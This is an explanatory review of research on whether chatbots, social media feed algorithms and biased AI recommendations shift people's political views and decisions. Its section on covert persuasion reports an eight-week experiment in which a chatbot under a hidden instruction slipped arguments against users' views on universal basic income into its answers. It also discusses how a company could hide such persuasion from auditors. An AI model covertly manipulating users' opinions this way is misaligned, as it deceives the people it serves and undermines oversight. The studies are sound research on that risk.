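Random assignment can show that an AI system changed people's opinions, but not how many people would encounter it outside the experiment. Participants are paid to read political arguments that they might otherwise ignore. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up long, fact-heavy discussions in normal life, although their participants went on for seven turns on average when they could have stopped after two and still been paid. Voters also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, which the experiment leaves out.

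Naaman argues that small effects can matter because so many people use the same models. He told Science News that to change the result of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That is true of a close election, but most of these experiments didn't measure whether a shift in opinion lasts until polling day or changes how anyone votes.

It is also unclear whether repeated exposure adds up. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 2.5 points, 40% of any shift survives each month, and the person has one such conversation a month. The total shift would then level off at

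2.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 4.2 points

More frequent conversations with a slanted AI system could shift opinions more in total, but the shift would be smaller if people tired of the same arguments. Single-session experiments can't show which happens. In the eight-week field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

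## Do chatbots change political views in ordinary use?

People usually open a chatbot for help with something like an email or a recipe. A company that wanted to use it to change their politics would have to wait for them to mention politics or have the chatbot bring it up. In most persuasion experiments, the researchers introduce the topic. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may therefore be harder than it looks. A field experiment that ended a month later supports his argument.

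### A chatbot that waits for an opening

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built their own assistant, with web search, voice and file uploads, so that people could use it much as they would use ChatGPT. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email and gave them four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

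1. 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
2. 1,106 people used the ordinary version.
3. 632 people used the ordinary version for eight weeks. During the final survey, they then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

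The hidden instruction allowed one or two sentences in favour of the assigned side per conversation, and only when the user was already discussing something like jobs, taxes or poverty. The researchers picked UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because everyday questions about money give a chatbot many chances to mention it. These were the effects, with opinion shifts measured towards the side the chatbot argued for:

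| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion on UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.069 SD, and the 1-point shift in votes could easily be chance. The open conversation moved people by the equivalent of about 12 points out of 100, as much as the stronger survey experiments did, so the topic and the models can't explain why the covert version had so little effect.

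### Who heard the argument

The 0.034 SD figure is an *intent-to-treat* estimate. It compares everyone who had the covert version with everyone who didn't, whether or not the chatbot ever mentioned UBI to them. That makes it the right figure for predicting how a hidden instruction would affect a company's users as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect on people who heard the argument.

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned universal basic income (UBI) to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end, still only 60% of the covert group had encountered the subject. The chatbot brought up UBI in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

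To estimate the effect on people who heard the argument, the researchers divided the intent-to-treat effect by the increase in the share of people who heard it:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD (0.068 before rounding)

The share is 51 points rather than 60 because some mentions didn't argue the assigned side. The calculation assumes the instruction could affect people only through these conversations.

Even people who heard the argument moved only about a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation. One reason is that the sentences about UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

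Timing probably also explains part of the tenfold gap between the two methods. The final survey measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while a covert remark could be weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. These people used the chatbot differently from the rest, so the comparison is only suggestive. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect lasted is unknown. If it faded as fast as GPT-4o's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, about 0.14 SD would have remained after a month.

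The researchers also tested whether people who had more persuasive conversations changed their opinions more. They replayed each person's earlier conversations with the hidden instruction switched on, to predict how often there would be a chance for the chatbot to bring up UBI. The third of people with the most predicted chances went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 in the lowest third, yet their opinions shifted no further. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief aside about UBI is a weak form of persuasion. That is plausible, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect that grows with each conversation. If every persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, well within the margin of error.

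### What users noticed

The instruction changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of UBI. Compared with users of the ordinary version, the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher for bias. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the other groups, but the researchers paid everyone who had at least ten conversations a week, so this doesn't show that dissatisfied customers would keep using the chatbot.

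Velez and colleagues see this as a dilemma for a company. It could increase the effect by raising politics more often or arguing harder, but more users would then notice. Outsiders could notice too, because hidden persuasion has to appear in the answers, and auditors can send a chatbot the same questions every week.

A real company would probably persuade users less than this experiment did on an issue like abortion, where people have firmer views, or without payments and suggested questions to keep users talking about money. It might persuade them more with a less restrained instruction or with post-training for persuasion. Participants had also known the assistant for only a month, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material.

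Like Naaman, the researchers point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. If half of voters used one chatbot and it moved their votes on a ballot measure by 1 point, the overall result would change by half a point.

### How often politics comes up

Survey estimates of how many people ask chatbots about politics vary widely. The Algorithms+Elections Project puts the share of American adults who ask them for election information at 8% to 40%, "depending on how you ask". A Pew survey also found the lower figure (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The higher one comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a third figure, from the polling firm Change Research.

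*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a British survey of 2,499 adults, conducted just after the July 2024 general election. The same respondents produced three different figures, which shows how much the wording can matter.

| Source | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Van Green | 8% of US adults | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections |
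| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* | 15% of registered US voters | Planning to seek political information from chatbots |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | 40% of US adults | Having used AI for election-related information |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 9% of eligible UK voters | Naming chatbots as a source of political information |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 13% of eligible UK voters | Having used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs before the election |
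| Luettgau and colleagues | 32% of UK chatbot users | The same |

The last two rows describe the same people, who are 13% of all voters but 32% of chatbot users because only about four in ten voters used chatbots. More people also remember looking something up than think of a chatbot as one of their sources. In the American figures, "AI" covers more than "chatbots", and current affairs include far more than an election. Pew's question is the narrowest, so its 8% is the best figure for deliberate use of chatbots in one campaign, but it is a poor measure of political use in general. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), so even 8% of adults is roughly one in six chatbot users.

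All of these questions can miss people who read an AI answer without asking for one. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of American adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. Most searches have nothing to do with politics, but someone who never opens a chatbot could still get political information from a language model this way.

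Politics also makes up a small part of what users ask. In Anthropic's sample of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September 2026, 5.75% were about politics and social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations in public datasets from 2023 to 2025. In those political conversations, most users wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few stated an opinion. People who let researchers publish their chats may not be typical, but Zu's 3.9% is close to Anthropic's 5.75%.

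These are shares of conversations, and even a small share can involve many people. People in the covert group of the UBI experiment had about 65 conversations each over eight weeks. At Claude's September rates, each person would have had three or four conversations about politics or social issues, and there would have been about one election conversation for every three people.

Use also rises at election time. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Requests for help choosing were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures than for prominent contests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian who turned to Claude when he faced 61 candidates for one office. Velez told the newspaper that chatbots probably benefit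 candidates who speak up more in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have started to publish material in formats that suit chatbots, such as bullet points.

The UBI experiment may understate a chatbot's influence in minor races. A voter who asks about an unfamiliar judge on the ballot raises the subject, wants an answer and has little prior opinion to defend. Survey experiments have found larger shifts on obscure questions than on presidential candidates, but no one has measured how much a chatbot's answers change votes in minor races.

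### Compared with a web search

Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration might otherwise have used a search engine, so the effect of switching depends on how the search would have changed their views. Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared the two with 1,147 British participants. Each participant researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy) using either a search engine or one of three chatbots. They rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four topics before and after the research.

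Both methods increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones. The two groups' gains differed by less than a tenth, within the range the researchers had decided in advance was too small to matter. The chatbot users finished in 18 minutes instead of 20.

Doing research also moved people towards progressive views, by about the same amount whether they used a search engine or a chatbot. Without a search group for comparison, the shift would have looked as if a left-leaning model had caused it. But similar effects don't prove that either source is neutral.

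In a second trial, with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no difference to what people believed. However, the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average. Both trials also used models from about 2024, none of them known for a strong slant, and compared them with searches that had no AI summaries, a kind of search many people can no longer easily make.

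### Years of a mild slant

The UBI experiment covered one issue for eight weeks, while a chatbot's default slant covers many issues and continues indefinitely. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that some effects of chatbots appear only with prolonged use, including persuasion spread so thinly over many sessions that no single one looks manipulative. The controlled trials they describe lasted between three and twelve weeks.

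Whether years of exposure add up depends mainly on how fast each push fades. With a steady monthly push the total levels off, as in the earlier example of one conversation a month. If a share s of the accumulated effect survives from one month to the next, an eight-week trial captures roughly 1 − s² of the final total:

| Effect surviving each month (s) | Share of the final effect visible after two months | Final effect, if the two-month effect is 0.034 SD |
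|---|---|---|
| 40% | 84% | 0.04 SD |
| 80% | 36% | 0.09 SD |
| 95% | 10% | 0.35 SD |

In the first row, years of covert argument would shift opinion hardly more than eight weeks did. In the last row, covert argument would eventually shift opinion as much as the open conversation did, but most of that shift would take nearly four years.

The best evidence for choosing between the rows comes from a pilot that Velez and colleagues ran on the same platform before the UBI experiment. They paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that was secretly instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to present both sides. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. At that rate, close to 40% of the effect remains after each month. The effect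 on one belief lasted longer. After eight weeks, people who had used the one-sided version were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, a little over half the original effect. This is a single question from a pilot, but beliefs about what experts think may fade more slowly than opinions do.

A company couldn't get around the fading by repeating the UBI method on every issue. To mention 20 issues as often as the chatbot mentioned UBI, it would have to insert a political remark into up to 68% of conversations, and users noticed the remarks even at 3.4%. A default slant avoids this problem because it affects only answers to political questions people ask, but for the same reason it reaches only a small share of conversations.

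People who switch chatbots might still encounter the same political influence. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models, none of which was instructed to persuade them. Participants' views shifted on many topics, and the differences between the models, which included Grok 4, were not statistically significant overall. Gradual influence on a whole society would require every product to push views in the same direction. But the shifts tended to match those in earlier *deliberative polls*, where citizens hear from competing experts and discuss the issues in small groups, so they may come from learning about the proposals. They also didn't measurably widen or narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

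Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that if AI were as persuasive in the real world as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now, since campaigns and intelligence agencies can use it. That counts against sudden, large effects, but a drift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation a year would be invisible without a comparison group, because many other things also change public opinion.

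A direct test would randomly assign people to chatbots that differ only in whether they lean slightly left, slightly right or neither way. The slant would apply to all political topics and be as strong as audits have found in real products. The test would run for at least a year or two without paying people to chat. Surveys would cover many issues, party loyalty and voting, and would continue after the slant ended to measure how much of any effect lasted.

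Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − R²) ÷ d²

The margin of error in the UBI experiment implies that people's earlier answers predict roughly 80% of the variation in their final answers. At that level, detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would take about 3,500 people per group. If opinions became less predictable over two years and the share fell to 50%, it would take about 8,700. Velez and colleagues sent nearly five million invitations to enrol 4,423 people. Mitchell and colleagues add that participants drop out of long trials, and that those who stay may behave differently because they know researchers are reading their conversations.

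An AI company could run the trial on its own customers much more cheaply, but secretly slanting the political answers they receive for a year would be hard to defend. Researchers could instead pay randomly chosen people to switch between existing chatbots with different measured slants. The chatbots would differ in other ways too, making it harder to tell whether the slant caused any change in views, but researchers wouldn't have to build a slanted chatbot. Researchers have already run similar experiments on social media by changing which posts people see.

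## Do social media feed algorithms shift political views?

A chatbot's slant matters mostly when users bring up politics, but social media can show political posts to people who opened the app for something else. About half of the posts in feeds that researchers collected from X users in 2023 were political, so a feed has far more chances to influence someone than a chatbot does.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

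A *chronological feed* shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Twitter, which became X in 2023, introduced a ranked feed in 2016. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, describe how it worked:

1. The software gathered posts from accounts the user followed, plus some from other accounts, such as posts that people they followed had liked.
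2. Machine-learning models predicted how likely the user was to like, repost or reply to each one. The models used the post's topic, the user's past behaviour, the author's record and how often the two had interacted.
3. The software ordered the posts using these predictions and some additional rules.

Here is a much simplified score, in which a reply counts as much as ten likes:

score = chance of a like + 10 × chance of a reply

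Suppose left-wing users argue with right-wing posts more often than right-wing users argue with left-wing ones:

| Reader | Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | Left-wing | 10% | 0.5% | 0.15 |
| Left-wing | Right-wing | 0% | 2% | 0.20 |
| Right-wing | Left-wing | 0% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | Right-wing | 10% | 0.5% | 0.15 |

Both readers see the right-wing post first, although the formula contains nothing about politics and the company may only want people to stay longer.

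For a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 715 American users of X let researchers record their feeds and answered questions about their personal values. The algorithm favoured posts that clashed with those values, especially for left-leaning users, according to *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026). The researchers suggest that people replied to posts they disliked and so received more of them. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had since cut such posts by a factor of about ten, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026). But these posts may anger people without persuading them, so a lopsided feed doesn't necessarily shift political views.

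### What "amplified" means

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed, it kept a random 1% of accounts on a chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues, several of them Twitter employees, compared these accounts with a random 4% that had the ranked feed. Between April and August 2020, they tracked tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries.

A party's *reach* is the number of people who had a tweet by at least one of its politicians on their screen for half a second or more. Its amplification is

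(share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

Amplification of 0% means a party reaches the same share of people on both feeds, and 100% means it reaches twice the share on the ranked feed. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party had the higher figure in six of the seven countries, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than mainstream ones.

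These figures compare a party's reach on the algorithmic feed with its own reach on the chronological feed, so a party can have high amplification and still reach fewer people than its rival. The chronological feed isn't neutral either, since it favours people who post often.

The result also applies only to parties, since individual politicians' amplification had no significant link to their party. Suppose two politicians reach the same 100 people on chronological feeds, and each reaches 200 people on ranked feeds, an amplification of 100%. If both still reach the same people, the party's amplification is also 100%. But if the extra 100 people are different for each politician, the party reaches 300 people, and its amplification is 200%. Right-wing parties may have gained because ranking showed their politicians' tweets to audiences that overlapped less.

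Huszár and colleagues did not establish why the parties differed, though they mention that parties use Twitter differently. They think their figures probably understate the effect of ranking, because people with chronological feeds also saw tweets that users with ranked feeds had shared.

All this happened before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. A later audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), found that the ranked feed amplified Musk's account far more than any other. Musk denied getting special treatment. Ranking by engagement would boost a very popular account anyway, so the audit can't show whether anyone intervened.

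### Switching the algorithm off, and on

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those who switched spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. But their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the parties did not change significantly.

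Two companion experiments on Facebook had no detectable effect on polarisation. One removed reshared posts, which cut political news in the feed by more than half, according to a summary by the science news service Scimex. The other reduced posts from like-minded sources, as Andrew Guess explains in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

The three experiments could not rule out very small effects, which the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) puts at up to about 0.03 standard deviations for *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. He also notes that participants had spent an average of only about six weeks on the altered feed when they answered the survey.

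Meta changed the ordinary feed during the experiment, which complicates the comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. In their data, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. The ordinary algorithm may therefore keep out less untrustworthy news than Guess and colleagues' figures suggest. The changes probably matter less for the findings on attitudes, since the average participant answered the survey close to election day.

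Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the switch in both directions. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American X users to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there:

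| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Views on policy and current events | 0.12 SD to the right | No significant change (0.02 SD) |
| Giving priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration | +4.7 points | +0.9 points, not significant |
| Calling the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points, not significant |
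| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points, not significant |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. The switch-off comparison included three times as many people as the switch-on comparison, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect. Its margin of error makes a leftward shift of more than about 0.03 standard deviations unlikely. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

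Switching on X's algorithmic feed had about three and a half times the effect of eight weeks of covert chatbot argument about universal basic income. It seems to have moved mainly Republicans and independents further right, while Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to be sure.

### Accounts that stay in the feed

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Some people who saw the extra conservative posts began to follow the activists who wrote them. A user who then returns to the chronological feed still sees those activists' posts. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained about 60% more posts from conservative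 accounts than those of people who had not.

This probably explains only part of the asymmetry, because the share of people following any conservative account rose by less than four percentage points, from 8.0% to 11.7%. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have reacted to the algorithm differently from those who had kept the default. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality.

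The X and Meta results conflict less than they appear to. Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, and doing so on X had no political effect either, so their experiment can't show whether Facebook's algorithm influenced people when they first encountered it. Both teams found no change in affective polarisation. The rightward shift on X appeared in views on current events, which are presumably easier to change than party loyalty.

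The studies also cover different platforms and years. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, stress that companies keep changing their algorithms and rarely help outsiders test them. The 2023 result may not hold for the current feed, especially if Musk has carried out his plan to let Grok choose the posts.

### Posts that attack the other side

Switching an algorithm off changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed exposure to only one kind of post. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. A language model scored political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four counted as polarising.

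The experiment ran on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days with their usual feed, some people spent a week with a browser extension that moved polarising posts far down the page. Others had an extension that added more polarising posts. Everyone rated supporters of the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Participants who saw fewer polarising posts rated their opponents 2.1 points higher than a control group did, and those who saw more rated them 2.5 points lower. Given the margins of error, either effect could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 4 points. Neither change significantly affected how often people visited X or liked posts. The effects did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that these posts push the parties apart instead of moving the public to one side.

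A longer experiment found no sign that such effects keep growing. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. The changes included promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties and adding reliable news. On average, the algorithms reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, narrowing the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 points. That is no more than Piccardi and colleagues achieved in a week, although the two studies used different algorithms and the browser extension in the longer one could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

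### When politicians and media adapt

An experiment on individuals changes what a few thousand people see while everybody else's posts stay the same. If a company changed its algorithm for all users, politicians and journalists would learn which posts did well under the new algorithm and write more of them. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking can change the supply of posts even if it has little direct effect on readers. Comparing the treatment and control groups misses this change because both see the altered supply. The political scientist Kevin Munger considers this feedback from audiences to producers by far the largest effect of social media.

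Stray and colleagues expect their own algorithms to work better across a whole platform for the same reason. In a simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed made the debate as a whole less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues had detected no effect on individuals' polarisation. The simulated result depends on assumptions about how people behave.

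Cunningham roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments would measure, partly because the experiments left participants' friends and families on the ordinary feed. On that estimate, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations (SD), just too small for those experiments to detect, would imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD. For comparison, affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020.

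He still doubts that social media caused most of that rise. It began about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it was largest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan material, and other countries went online without a consistent rise in polarisation. The evidence about people who stay offline is weaker than it looks, because a politician who learns to attack opponents on X may do the same on television. But changes in how politicians and media behave because of social media can't explain a trend that started before it.

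This evidence is about hostility between the parties, and nobody has a comparable estimate of whether feeds have moved the country left or right. In the posts Gauthier and colleagues collected, X's algorithm appears to have favoured activists on both sides. Liberal activists accounted for 12.9% of posts in the chronological feed and 16.1% in the algorithmic one, while conservative activists accounted for 8.4% and 11.0%. News organisations' share was 26.7% in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one. Journalists who wanted more readers on X therefore had a reason to write more like activists, whatever their politics.

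## Do people take over an AI system's racial and gender biases?

An AI system's racial and gender biases can affect people's decisions in two ways. A recruiter who follows a biased recommendation turns away the wrong applicants, even if her own view of them never changes. She might also absorb the bias and apply it later to decisions made without AI, so the harm could spread beyond the cases where the system gives advice.

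### Choosing applicants with a biased assistant

Most employers keep a person in the process. In a 2024 survey by the careers website Resume Builder, only 21% of companies let software reject applicants without human review. To see whether a reviewer would correct a racial bias, Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), ran an experiment with 528 people in the United States:

1. Participants read a description of a job and had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for interview.
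2. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Earlier raters had found these four about equally qualified. Names and membership of student or cultural groups signalled race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified.
3. Participants did the first round alone. In three more rounds they saw recommendations labelled as an AI system's, which the researchers had set in advance.
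4. One of those rounds recommended a candidate from each group. In the other two, the recommendations favoured one group, either moderately or completely.

Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often white candidates got two of the three places:

| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
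| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

People working alone showed no significant racial preference. With a moderately biased assistant, their choices matched its recommendations almost exactly, whichever group it favoured.

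The 90% figure is the share of rounds with a white majority, so it doesn't measure how much any one candidate's chances changed. If p is that share, each white candidate's chance of an interview is (1 + p) ÷ 2 and each non-white candidate's is (2 − p) ÷ 2. Without AI, both were about 75%. With the completely biased assistant, they were 95% for white candidates and 55% for non-white candidates, an impact ratio of 0.58. The moderate bias gives a ratio of 0.71, which is also below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

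People who called the AI's recommendations unimportant were still sometimes influenced by them. Their choices hardly changed when it recommended white candidates for well-paid jobs and non-white candidates for low-paid ones, perhaps because they recognised the stereotype, but moved by 49 percentage points when it did the opposite.

Participants who had first taken an *implicit association test*, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with ideas such as high status, chose Black candidates for well-paid jobs about 13% more often. Employers already use such tests in bias training, but this result is weak evidence that the training works, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant and participants could easily have guessed from a test about race what the experiment was about.

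The experiment probably overstates how closely a careful recruiter would follow a biased tool. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so agreeing with the AI never meant choosing a weaker one. Participants also picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, so some weren't reading closely. The researchers excluded those rounds. But real recruiters are often in a hurry too, and they rarely know that two applicants are equally good.

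The moderate bias copied that of the embedding models that favoured white names in Wilson and Caliskan's résumé simulation. Gao and colleagues found that most chat models since 2024 lean slightly the other way. Recruiters would presumably follow that preference just as readily.

### Judges with a risk score

Judges follow software much less closely. In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommending that those with low scores avoid jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off. Those who narrowly got the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of all defendants who got the recommendation avoided jail or prison.

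The score did not include race, but Black defendants had substantially higher scores. Even so, the researchers detected no change in the statewide racial gap in sentences, although they could not rule out a relative increase of 12% in the length of Black defendants' sentences. Judges already gave Black defendants harsher sentences before the score existed.

The gap between Black and white defendants grew in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because of the scores themselves and partly because of the exceptions judges made. Across the state, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to show leniency to a Black defendant in the highest-risk group than to a white defendant with a similar score.

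Young defendants benefited when judges departed from the software's recommendations. Following every recommendation would have raised the chance of incarceration for people under 23 by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual increase was 4 points, because judges continued to treat youth as a reason for leniency.

In Kentucky, a recommendation that treated everyone with the same score alike still widened a racial gap. Defendants got a score from 0 to 24, and 14 or more counted as high risk, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Judges could already see the risk level, but from June 2011 they also received a recommendation not to require money bail if the risk was low or moderate. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that decisions not to require money bail became about 50% more common. A revised version (Albright, 2025) accounts for judges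 who had ignored the scores before the change, and estimates the effect of the recommendation itself at 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Here is an invented example in which every defendant has the same score and each court treats both races alike:

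| | White defendants | Black defendants | Lenient decisions before | Lenient decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court 1 | 80 | 20 | 30% | 50% |
| Court 2 | 20 | 80 | 30% | 35% |
| Both, white defendants | 100 | | 30% | 47% |
| Both, Black defendants | | 100 | 30% | 38% |

Everyone is better off, but there is now a 9-point gap where there was none before. Auditing the score would not reveal the gap, nor would auditing either court. The racial result deserves less confidence than the overall effect because it comes from the 2024 draft and no longer appears in the abstract of the 2025 version.

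These findings complicate the COMPAS dispute, which was about the errors in the scores, because results also depend on how judges use the scores. Judges may disregard a biased score, or produce unequal results by following even-handed recommendations selectively. Overriding the software is not a reliable remedy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendation. The other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness.

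### Advice or information?

Albright suggests that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed the policy if a released defendant commits a crime. A prediction alone offers less protection because the judge still has to decide how to act on it.

Hammaad Adam and colleagues (2022) also found that the form of the advice mattered, in an experiment on emergency calls. They asked clinicians and members of the public whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions didn't depend on the person's race or religion. When a biased model recommended calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men, both groups followed it. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions remained unbiased. Employers might therefore reduce the influence of a biased tool by having it flag facts about applicants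 instead of recommending whom to interview, though they would need to test that on real hiring decisions.

### Mistakes that remain after the AI has gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI system's mistakes without it. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells, and diagnosed a fictional disease according to which colour was more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most images but was always wrong about one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. These were the error rates on that type in the third experiment, in which 197 people did half of the task with the AI and half without:

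| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

People who started with the AI's help kept making its mistake after the help was removed. They also repeated it on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. The other group practised alone first, but they made the mistake too once they had the AI's help. About 81% of participants had noticed that the AI made errors.

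The habit faded faster in the second experiment, where the error rate fell from 35% with the AI to 18% without it, compared with 5% among people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but participants did the unassisted part directly after the assisted one. The results show that a bias can persist after the advice stops, but not whether it lasts until the next day.

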